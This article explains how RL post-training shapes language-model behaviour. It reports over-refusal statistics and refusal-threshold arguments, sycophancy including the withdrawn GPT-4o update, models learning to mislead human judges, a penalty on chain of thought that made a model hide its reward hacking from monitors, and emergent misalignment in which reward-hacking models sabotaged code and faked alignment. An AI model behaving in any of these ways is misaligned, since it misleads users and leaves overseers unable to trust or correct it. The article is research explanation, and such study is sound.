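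The rates are extreme because these were SFT runs on models that rarely refused beforehand. But RL could teach the same association if its harmful and harmless prompts differ in wording as well as intent, because a policy that reacts to the wording would then earn full reward.

Irrelevant wording can also stop a model from refusing. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, describe a model that refuses a plain request for help with a bomb but complies when the user frames the request as realistic fiction. They train the model to respond to the disguised request as it would to the plain one, using its own responses to plain requests as training examples.

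### How the reward sets the threshold

Even a model that weighs intent perfectly will refuse some harmless requests, because many requests are ambiguous. How many it refuses depends on the reward. Let $p$ be the chance that a request is harmful, $C_h$ the penalty for answering a harmful request, and $C_r$ the penalty for refusing a harmless one. The expected penalty is $pC_h$ for answering and $(1-p)C_r$ for refusing, so refusing pays when

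$$p > \frac{C_r}{C_r+C_h}$$

If the penalty is 20 for a harmful answer and 1 for a needless refusal, refusing has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of harm is above 1 in 21, or 4.8%. A model that perfectly maximized this reward would refuse a request that is 95% likely to be harmless.

| Cost of a harmful answer, if a needless refusal costs 1 | Refuse when the chance of harm exceeds |
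|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 17% |
| 20 | 4.8% |
| 100 | 1.0% |

A model learns when to refuse from its training prompts, which are harmful much more often than prompts in ordinary use because developers seek out harmful ones. If half of the training prompts with a certain phrasing are harmful, the model does well in training by refusing them all. But if only one in 1,000 such prompts from real users is harmful, refusing them all is wrong 999 times out of 1,000.

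The rarity of harmful requests also affects how refusals look to the public. Suppose 1,000 of a million requests are harmful, and a model refuses 99% of the harmful ones and 2% of the rest. It refuses 990 harmful requests and 19,980 harmless ones, so harmful requests make up less than 5% of its refusals. To raise that share to half, the model would have to refuse only about one in 1,000 harmless requests.

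Refusals can be worthwhile even when few of the refused requests are harmful, depending on how much worse it is to answer a harmful request than to refuse a harmless one. If it is 20 times as bad, the refusals in this example prevent 19,800 points of harm and lose 19,980 points of help, so the model would do very slightly better by answering everything. If it is 100 times as bad, the refusals are clearly worthwhile. A developer can also set different ratios for different subjects, with a higher one for weapons than for rude jokes.

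### Measuring over-refusal

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both kinds of error in more than 20 open models in May. They used OR-Bench, XSTest and two tests about social groups, with another language model to classify the answers. Some of the OR-Bench results were:

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.04% | 13.8% |
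| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.26% | 4.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.32% | 0.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.7% | 0.46% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Airavata refused more harmless requests than any other model tested, but still answered one harmful request in nine. Across all the models, the two error rates were almost uncorrelated (−0.03).

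One of the safe prompts in XSTest asks how to kill a Python process, meaning a running computer program. Llama 2 declined to explain how to harm "any living being, including a Python process". The published refusal rates for safe prompts run from 0 to 11.1%, but they are probably too low. Each matches a whole number of refusals out of 450, the size of the full test, but only 250 of those prompts are safe. Dividing the same refusals by 250 would raise the highest rate to 20% and Llama-3-8B's from 4.2% to 7.6%.

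Mentions of social groups can also trigger refusals. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16% of the harmless prompts about Jewish people in one test, and Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a user who said they were proud to be Jewish. Models may learn this association from hate-speech data, which mentions the groups that people attack.

The over-refusal measurements are fairly dependable, since two judge models produced almost the same ranking (a correlation of 0.99), but for harmful answers the correlation was only 0.36. The audit covers no proprietary models, and many of the open models date from 2024 or earlier, so these rates don't describe the leading assistants of late 2026.

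### Moving the threshold, or telling requests apart better

Developers still face a trade-off despite the missing correlation. Within one model, a stronger tendency to refuse raises the refusal rates for both harmful and harmless requests, as it did in Joad and colleagues' experiments. But models differ in how well they tell the two kinds of request apart, and a good model can refuse more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones than a poor model.

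We can separate the two effects with a simple calculation. Suppose every request has a suspicion score, and the scores of harmless and harmful requests follow two bell curves of equal width. The model refuses every request that scores above a threshold.

| Distance between the two averages | Harmless refused, if it refuses 95% of harmful | Harmless refused, if it refuses 99% of harmful |
|---|---|---|
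| 3 standard deviations | 9% | 25% |
| 4 standard deviations | 0.9% | 5% |

Changing the penalties in the reward moves a model along a row, but to move down to the next row the model must get better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Xue and colleagues' matched examples seem to have improved this ability, since they prevented nearly all the refusals of mathematics problems with a small loss of safety.

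OpenAI's safe-completions method, which the company introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, changes the choice itself. Under the earlier training, the model either complied or refused, depending on the apparent intent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* describes how OpenAI's o3 fully answered a technical question about igniting fireworks, then refused when a slightly different wording asked for the same information. The new method scores the answer instead. One reward model rates its safety $s$ and another its helpfulness $h$, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is

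$$r = h \cdot s$$

A fully detailed but dangerous answer might have $h=1$ and $s=0$, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal is safe but unhelpful, so it might have $h=0.1$ and $s=1$, for a reward of 0.1. A general explanation that leaves out the dangerous details might earn 0.6. Pointing the user to a safe alternative also counts as helpful.

Allowing partial answers can raise the threshold for refusing. Suppose the penalties are still 20 for fully answering a harmful request and 1 for refusing a harmless one, and a partial answer has a penalty of 2 if the request is harmful and 0.3 if it is harmless. A full answer is then best when the chance of harm is below 1.6%, a partial answer is best between 1.6% and 26%, and refusing is best above 26%. Without the partial option, refusing was best above 4.8%.

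OpenAI trained two otherwise matching models, one with the old method and one with the new, and had people judge their answers to 2,000 prompts related to illicit behaviour. The judges rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, against 87% of the old model's. They found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the old one in 30%. On malicious requests about illicit behaviour, however, OpenAI's automatic grader found slightly more unsafe answers from the new model than from the old one. OpenAI thinks the new model's unsafe answers were mostly less serious.

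So safe-completions improved the trade-off by more than moving the threshold. It is less clear how much they reduced over-refusal. With the automatic grader, helpfulness rose most on malicious requests, where a flat refusal scores lowest and a refusal with safety advice scores higher. The gain on benign requests was small. The two models differed in both their SFT examples and their rewards, so the comparison doesn't isolate the contribution of RL.

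Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, try to improve the model's judgement of ambiguous requests. They argue that reasoning about safety often just approves a decision to refuse that the model has already made. In their method, the model receives one reward for exploring harmful possibilities in its reasoning and another for ending with a safe answer. On harmless prompts, it receives a reward for helpfulness.

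Applying the sum of the two rewards to the whole text made the reasoning more and more harmful, even on harmless prompts, and made the answers to those prompts less helpful. Kim and Kumar therefore ran the GRPO calculation separately for each part, so the reasoning tokens get one advantage and the answer tokens another. This also gives the model frequent practice at reaching a safe answer after harmful reasoning, which ordinary RL rarely provides.

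They combined resistance to jailbreaks and compliance with harmless requests in one score from 0 to 1. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 0.930, compared with 0.892 for the same model trained with a single reward for safe answers and 0.909 for an earlier safety-trained model with 7 billion parameters. No model in the comparison did better on both measures, which suggests that the method improved the trade-off and didn't just change how readily the model refuses. However, the score is a quadratic mean, which favours uneven results, so a model that resisted every attack by refusing everything would still get 0.71. The method has also been tested only on a small model, and the model's reasoning can contain harmful material even when it refuses to answer, so a developer would need to hide that reasoning from users.

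## What happens when the reward is an imperfect measure of what people want?

Early in RLHF, answers that the reward model scores higher are usually better. Later, the policy finds answers that score well for other reasons, such as their length or confident tone. The reward then keeps rising while the true quality of the answers peaks and falls. Researchers call this over-optimisation. It is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

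### How far can training go before quality falls?

Tracking true quality throughout training would take an enormous number of human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. They had it judge 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these verdicts. They then ran RL against the smaller models and used the large one to measure true quality. The results fitted the formula

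$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}})}$$

$R$ is the true reward compared with that of the starting policy $\pi_{\text{init}}$, and $d$ measures how far the policy has moved from it. The constant $a$ reflects how much quality improves with distance, and $b$ how strongly over-optimisation pulls it back down. The slope of the curve is $a - b\log d - b$. Setting this to zero gives the peak:

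$$d^* = \exp\!\Big(\frac{a}{b}-1\Big), \qquad R(d^*) = b\,d^*$$

The true reward falls back to its starting value at $d=e^{a/b}$, which is $e\approx 2.7$ times as far out as the peak. Suppose $a$ is 0.4 and $b$ is 0.12:

| Distance $d$ | KL divergence $d^2$ | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 25 | 1.03 |
| 10.3 | 106 | 1.24 |
| 20 | 400 | 0.81 |
| 28 | 784 | 0.00 |

Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, while $a$ hardly changed. In the example, lowering $b$ from 0.12 to 0.10 moves the peak from a distance of 10.3 to 20.1 and raises its height from 1.24 to 2.0. More comparisons also helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. A larger policy peaked at almost the same distance as a smaller one. The formula can't be right very close to the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

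Part of any high score is luck. If the measured reward is the sum of the true reward and independent random noise, and these two follow bell curves of equal width, only half of each gain in the measured reward is a gain in the true reward. The true reward would then rise more slowly than the measured reward, but it would never fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall actually seen in the true reward mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, a reward model may learn from answers of ordinary length that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length well after it stops helping.

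*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the same curve fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. A quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall in quality is better established than the exact formula. Correcting for length did not prevent over-optimisation.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of human data to the picture. In a simplified model of the problem, they proved that the gain in true reward is at most

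$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true quality among answers, $K$ the KL divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons, and $p$ the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit from $K$ is easiest to see in best-of-n sampling, where the KL divergence grows roughly as $\log n$ and the best of $n$ draws from a bell curve lies about $\sqrt{2\log n}$ standard deviations above the average. The limit from $M$ arises because $M$ comparisons can provide information about at most $2M$ answers.

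In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, a formula of this kind explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. The formula implies that human data has steeply diminishing returns. If $p$ is one half, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the limit by only about 12%. The formula also implies that the KL divergence a developer allows should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. However, Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n sampling and direct reweighting of answers rather than RL. Gao and colleagues found that RL uses far more KL divergence for the same improvement, so developers can't apply the same numbers to RL.

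### When people prefer the wrong answer

In these experiments, the large reward model was right by definition, but real people sometimes prefer a worse answer, for instance because it agrees with them. A model that learns to gain approval this way is called sycophantic, and a reward model that predicted people's choices perfectly would still reward this behaviour.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested. When a user questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions. Llama 2's accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer.

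To look for the cause, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's human preference data, had GPT-4 label each pair for 23 features, and calculated how well each feature predicted people's choices. No feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, but people also favoured truthful answers.

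Training can greatly magnify a small preference. Suppose people choose the more agreeable of two otherwise equal answers 56% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the agreeable answer's reward is higher by $\log(0.56/0.44)\approx 0.24$. If the KL penalty coefficient $\beta$ is 0.1, the exact solution of the RL objective multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer over the other by $e^{2.4}\approx 11$.

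Real answers also differ in other ways people care about, and the measured effects of training on sycophancy were mixed. As Anthropic trained Claude 2 with RL, its feedback became more sycophantic and it repeated users' mistakes more often. But it was already sycophantic when RL began, so pretraining and SFT must also have contributed. Using the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model reduced some forms of sycophancy.

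Sharma and colleagues also tested this reward model on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception higher than a brief correction 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, it usually scored higher than the false answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the false answer still scored higher 45% of the time. The test was severe because the researchers had picked each false answer from 4,096 attempts for its high score.

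Two papers from November 2026 suggest that preference data only partly explains sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* examined three datasets and found that preferred answers agreed with the user somewhat more on average, but ties were common and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. *Don't Blame The Preferences* measured how strongly training examples activate a direction for sycophancy inside models, and found that preference data was not consistently more sycophantic than SFT data. RL could still contribute to sycophancy, because it can magnify a tendency in the data, while SFT copies the tendency at about its original strength.

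### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI first explained the model's sycophancy by saying it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI's later *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check.

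An invented example shows how a change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the main reward scores an honest answer one point above a flattering one, and the user ratings score the flattering one two points higher. With weights of 80% and 20%, the honest answer scores 0.4 points higher overall. With weights of 60% and 40%, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher, and RL starts to push the model toward flattery. OpenAI has not published the real weights. It also described its explanation as an early assessment, and gave no results from training without the new reward.

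OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. The automatic tests looked good, and the users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and went ahead with the release. The user trial was unlikely to reveal the problem because it measured much the same approval as the new reward. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a release.

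### Persuasive but wrong

Flattery is fairly easy for people to notice once they look for it, but it is harder to notice that a model has become better at defending wrong answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge answers from before and after RLHF. In one task, a model answered a question about a long story and argued for its choice, and people had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and people had ten minutes to test it.

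Accuracy barely improved, but people approved more of the answers. They also accepted wrong answers more often:

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preference data | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

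After RLHF, the model invented more convincing quotations and argued more consistently for its wrong answers. Its incorrect programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. The researchers had rewarded the model for programs that passed the two simplest tests in the dataset, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly wrote simple tests.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in this experiment's code. The code cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500, so the model being trained couldn't have worked out the answer in 86% to 88% of cases. The reward model didn't receive the story at all. Because neither model could reliably identify true answers, training could reward little except persuasiveness.

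Chandna and colleagues repeated the version with general preference data, using a newer model and giving both models the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer increased at the expense of accuracy. They did not repeat the human evaluation or the other two versions, but they found that the original code had also cut short about a third of the programming prompts. The original figures are therefore poor evidence about ordinary RLHF. They are more informative about tasks where the judge can't check the facts, and such tasks become more common as models take on harder work.

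### Repairing a reward for auditors

In October 2026, Anthropic tested a fix on models that audit other models. An auditor talks to a target model to find out whether it has a hidden unwanted behaviour. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) used RL to train Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, as an auditor.

The researchers first tried two rewards that scored one investigation at a time. One gave points for how concerning the target's behaviour looked, and the auditor learned to produce alarming findings by pressing targets to confess. The other gave a reward of 1 or 0 on targets in which the researchers had planted a behaviour through instructions. Under it, the auditor became aggressive and manipulative, and stated conclusions it had not established.

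Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare two investigations of the same target in the same scenario. They also made half of the training targets harmless. An auditor trained only on harmful targets can do well by always reporting a problem, just as a model trained only on harmful prompts can do well by always refusing.

| | Haiku 4.5 after RL | Claude Opus 4.6, a larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Audit quality | 72.7 | 68.0 |
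| Realism of the investigation | 14.0 | 13.1 |

The auditor's realism score rose from 4.6 during training, although the reward did not target realism separately. Its score for avoiding false alarms stayed at 99.6. The trained auditor mostly ran controlled experiments, varying the scenario and comparing the target's responses. It also did well on harder targets whose hidden behaviour came from finetuning. Rosu and Wang report that comparing pairs made the reward harder to exploit, and that the harmless targets were necessary to keep false alarms rare. The comparisons still depend on a judge, so with longer training the auditor might learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses too.

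### How a penalty can hide misconduct

Before a reasoning model exploits its reward, it often writes out its plan to do so. Penalising such reasoning can teach the model to omit the plan while still exploiting the reward.

Suppose an honest attempt at a programming task passes the tests 40% of the time, while a shortcut always passes them without solving the task. The model receives a penalty of 0.8 whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut.

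| Behaviour | Average reward without the penalty | Average reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Shortcut, mentioned in the reasoning | 1 | 0.2 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 1 | 1 |

Once the penalty is added, taking a shortcut silently earns the model more reward than anything else, whereas before, silence had no advantage. If the model almost never takes shortcuts silently, training may at first move it towards honest attempts. This could explain why OpenAI's earlier paper *CoT Monitoring* (2025) found that adding a monitor of the reasoning to the reward improved behaviour when optimisation was light, but that models could learn to hide their intentions with more optimisation.

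*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty meant for shortcuts also apply to the model's reasoning. According to Google's safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), open discussion of shortcuts, measured by terms related to hacking, fell by 61% during the run, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

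If those signs track the number of shortcuts, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end, and the number that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from about 11 to 46. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This supports Google's view that the penalty made the model mention shortcuts less often, though the run was small and not part of training any released model.

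Such accidents don't always do measurable damage. OpenAI also graded its models' reasoning by mistake during RL, but presented evidence that the models had not become harder to monitor. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. Anthropic has made similar mistakes more than once, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*.

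### How well do the countermeasures work?

The KL penalty is the standard defence against over-optimisation, but it may do little more than slow training down. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, true quality depended only on how far the policy had moved, and the penalty just made the policy stop earlier. They caution that this result may depend on the training settings. *ARMOR* (2026) tried to rescue a deteriorating training run by penalising distance from the model's best version so far. Even with $\beta$ at 0.1, the model improved only briefly before training became unstable.

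The KL penalty also grows slowly for answers that become much more likely. If an answer becomes 1,000 times as likely, it contributes $\log 1000\approx 6.9$ to the KL divergence each time the policy gives it. The chi-squared divergence, another measure of distance, averages the probability ratio, not its logarithm, so the same answer contributes 1,000. According to *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026), earlier work proved guarantees for penalties based on this measure that the KL penalty can't provide.

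A model can also concentrate its changes where they add little to the KL penalty. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) studies training without known solutions, which rewards the final answer that most of the model's attempts agree on. The model can earn this reward by always giving the same final answer. The KL penalty adds up over tokens, so changing a few tokens at the end adds much less to it than changing the whole chain of reasoning.

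Developers can avoid the decline by stopping training early if they know when quality has peaked. The reward doesn't show this, because it is still rising at that point. They need a separate measure of quality that doesn't share the reward's errors, which OpenAI lacked in April 2025.

Another approach is to train several reward models and combine their scores. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) trained five on the same data with different random seeds, then used either the lowest of the five scores or their average minus a penalty for disagreement. With a small KL penalty of 0.01, both methods prevented over-optimisation without a noticeable loss of quality. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as large, which made the results clearly worse.

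Taking the lowest score from several reward models works only if at least one of them gives a bad answer a low score. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that policies still exploited errors that all the reward models shared. Combining reward models that were pretrained separately worked better than combining ones that differed only in finetuning.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a formula for the limit. If $J$ judges have errors of variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$, the variance of their average error is

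$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J}+\frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

If judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five judges' scores reduces the variance to 60% of a single judge's. Averaging 100 reduces it only to 50.5%, about the same as two independent judges would. Disagreement between judges can't reveal an error they all make. Afrin and Shihab prove that finding such an error requires outside information, such as an exact check of the answer, or further assumptions about the errors.

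Gao and colleagues also estimated the benefit of collecting new human comparisons during training, as Meta did for *Llama 2*. They split a distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds, each with a newly trained reward model. If $a$ and $b$ stay the same and the distances add up, the final true reward is

$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\left(a-b\log\frac{d}{k}\right)=d\,(a-b\log d)+b\,d\log k$$

In the earlier example, four rounds would raise the true reward at distance 10.3 from 1.2 to about 3.0. This estimate is probably too high, because shorter rounds depend more on the part of the curve where the formula is least reliable. New comparisons also can't correct for mistakes in what people prefer, as with the GPT-4o update, where the thumbs-up ratings were recent human feedback too.

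Automatic checks avoid errors of human judgement, but they need to be thorough. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead of approval or simple tests, the model became more accurate and its mistakes misled people far less often. After training that rewarded passing only the two simplest tests, the model wrote one program that passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. Before RL, its program for the same problem had passed 58.3%.

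## How does reinforcement learning change behaviour that the reward does not mention?

An RL update makes high-scoring answers more likely, along with whatever other properties those answers tend to have. Even a perfectly accurate reward can therefore change behaviour that it doesn't measure. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) compares this with the breeding of silver foxes by the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev, which began in 1959. Belyaev chose the parents only for tameness, but within a few generations the foxes also had floppy ears, curled tails and spotted coats.

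### Traits that travel with the reward

Suppose an automatic check rewards only correctness. Half of a model's answers are correct. Half flatter the user, and these are correct more often than the rest, perhaps because the polite writers in the pretraining data were also careful. An update multiplies the probability of each correct answer by 1.5 and of each wrong answer by 0.5.

| Answer | Before the update | Factor | After the update |
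|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and flattering | 35% | 1.5 | 52.5% |
| Correct and plain | 15% | 1.5 | 22.5% |
| Wrong and flattering | 15% | 0.5 | 7.5% |
| Wrong and plain | 35% | 0.5 | 17.5% |

Flattery rises from 50% to 60%, although the reward does not score flattery. On average, the update multiplies the probability of flattering answers by 1.2 and that of plain answers by 0.8.

Soubki and colleagues derive a general formula for such changes. Let $s(x,y)$ measure how strongly answer $y$ to prompt $x$ shows a trait, for instance 1 for a flattering answer and 0 for a plain one. Let $T$ be the average of $s$ over the model's answers, and let $\omega(x,y)$ be an answer's probability after the update divided by its probability before. If the update also changes an answer's score by $\Delta s$, the average changes by

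$$\Delta T=\mathbb{E}\big[\omega\,(s+\Delta s)\big]-\mathbb{E}[s]=\operatorname{Cov}(\omega,s)+\mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]$$

with all averages taken over the old model's answers. The covariance is $\mathbb{E}[\omega s]-\mathbb{E}[\omega]\,\mathbb{E}[s]$. The second step works because $\omega$ always averages 1, since the new probabilities must add up to one. In the example, the covariance is $0.5\times1.2-1\times0.5=0.1$, which is the ten-point rise in flattery.

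This is the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait from one generation to the next. Its last term is zero for any trait visible in the output, such as flattery, because the same answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model writes it. The term matters for traits measured inside the network, where an update can change the activations that the same text produces.

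If further updates keep tripling the odds of a correct answer, flattery rises to 66%, then 69%, but never above 70%, its share among correct answers. Once every answer is correct, the rewards no longer differ, so training stops increasing flattery. This limit assumes that updates treat all correct answers alike. A real network might learn flattery as a general habit and go past 70%.

The equation follows from the definitions, so it holds for SFT as well as RL. It can't forecast anything, because calculating $\omega$ requires the updated model. Experiments can test whether a modest sample of answers gives a good estimate of the change, and show which traits spread in practice.

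### Learning to follow wrong hints

Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with only half a billion parameters, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Some runs had no hints. In the others, each prompt contained a hint, such as "Another person suggested D", and the hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was right. The researchers then gave each model 512 questions, each with two different wrong hints, and measured how much more often it chose a wrong option when the hint suggested it.

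By the end of training, the models whose training hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. By then, wrong hints had almost no effect on the models trained with less accurate hints or none.

The odds of guessing correctly explain the divide. The questions had four options, so a model that can't do the sum is right 25% of the time if it guesses. Following hints that are right half the time doubles its reward compared with guessing. Hints that are right 25% of the time are no better than guessing, and hints that are right 10% of the time are worse.

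So this trait differs from the foxes' floppy ears, because following the hint was a good way to earn the reward during training, while floppy ears did not make a fox tamer. Human raters can make a model sycophantic by preferring answers that agree with them, but in this experiment an error-free automatic check had a similar effect. The experiment was tiny, with 1,600 questions per run and single-letter answers. A model that could already do the arithmetic would have had much less to gain from the hints.

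The Price equation accounted closely for the change. The sum of the estimated covariances over all of training was within 0.033 of the measured change, on a scale where 1 means the hint always determines the answer.

A second experiment tracked 15 patterns of activity inside a 2-billion-parameter model during 20 updates on grade-school mathematics. Patterns that accompanied correct answers at the start generally grew stronger, and those that accompanied wrong answers generally weakened. The estimated and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98. But the patterns levelled off after three to five updates while accuracy kept rising, so a trait's initial correlation with reward indicated the direction of its change but not the size. To remove the last term of the equation, the researchers froze the part of the network where they measured the patterns, which would rarely be practical in a real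 training run.

### Reasoning in strange language

Some reasoning models increasingly write non-standard or seemingly meaningless language in their chains of thought. Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, proves that SFT limits this drift but RLVR does not. SFT penalises every departure from the example's wording, whereas RLVR automatically checks the final answer and gives the same reward to clear reasoning and to gibberish that reaches the same result.

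In Koller's experiments, drift arose when RL trained models on new kinds of reasoning task, where the base model could not be made to show the desired behaviour. On such tasks, the model may produce no solution in ordinary language for RL to reinforce, so RL can reinforce whatever notation first works.

Developers can reward a model for reasoning in ordinary language, as DeepSeek did for R1, but Koller proves that any limit on drift also limits the expected reward. If the proof's assumptions hold for the largest models, developers who want reasoning that people can read and monitor will have to give up some performance.

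### Which training pressure is responsible?

A real training run has many sources of pressure, such as a correctness check, a reward model, a length limit and a KL penalty. The Price equation gives only their combined effect on a trait. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published on 3 December 2026, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition to separate their effects. Researchers at Apollo Research, which studies deceptive and otherwise misaligned behaviour in AI, wrote the paper with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research.

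The framework measures which training pressures make a trait more or less common. According to Apollo Research, debates about how RL changes models rest mostly on qualitative arguments, and measurements would let researchers compare and test those arguments. A developer who knew which pressure had made a bad trait more common could change that pressure instead of training against the trait. The team checked the framework on several models and RL pipelines.

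The flattery example illustrates the general idea of such a breakdown, though not the framework's own formulas. Each factor in the table equals one plus the answer's reward minus the average reward, with a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. The change in flattery is then the covariance between reward and flattery, and if the reward has several parts, their covariances with flattery add up. Correctness contributes +10 percentage points. If the developer also gave plain answers a bonus of 0.2 for brevity, the bonus would contribute $-0.2\times0.25=-0.05$, or −5 points, and flattery would rise by only five points.

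In a neural network the sum is harder to do, because reinforcing one answer also changes the probability of others.

### When cheating spreads

The clearest evidence of such an effect in a large model comes from *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published in November 2025. They taught a model ways to make programming tests pass without solving the task, either in its prompt or through training on documents that described them. They then ran RL on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, and the model learned to cheat, as expected.

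The model also began to misbehave in ways that had earned it no reward. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals, pretended to share its developers' aims, and tried to sabotage code while working as a programming agent. Golechha, Black and Bloom write that models that discover reward hacks go on to misbehave on unrelated tests. Their team at the UK AI Security Institute has rebuilt both versions of the experiment and published its code and some of the trained models.

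Anthropic's researchers then gave the model ordinary RLHF safety training, using chat-like prompts. Afterwards it behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, so a developer who tested only conversations would have missed the problem.

Soubki and colleagues suggest that trait hitchhiking could cause this kind of spread, but they haven't tested this. Sabotage and cheating rarely occur in the same answer, so a correlation within the coding tasks can't fully explain the spread. The equation would correctly describe a rise in sabotage on other prompts, but it wouldn't explain why reinforcing a cheat in one setting makes sabotage more likely in another.

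The study shows that a flaw in the reward for one type of task can affect behaviour far outside that type of task. It doesn't measure how often models would discover the cheats unaided, because Anthropic's researchers supplied the knowledge of them.

### Working for the grader

A model might also learn to work out what the grader (whatever scores its answers) will reward and produce that, which is a more general strategy than any particular cheat. This is hard to detect, because such a model behaves identically to one that pursues its developers' aims whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended.

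In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separate the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model bases its behaviour on such beliefs. OpenAI's short account of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), includes a simple example from one transcript. A user asked for a random odd number, but the model answered 4 after a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers.

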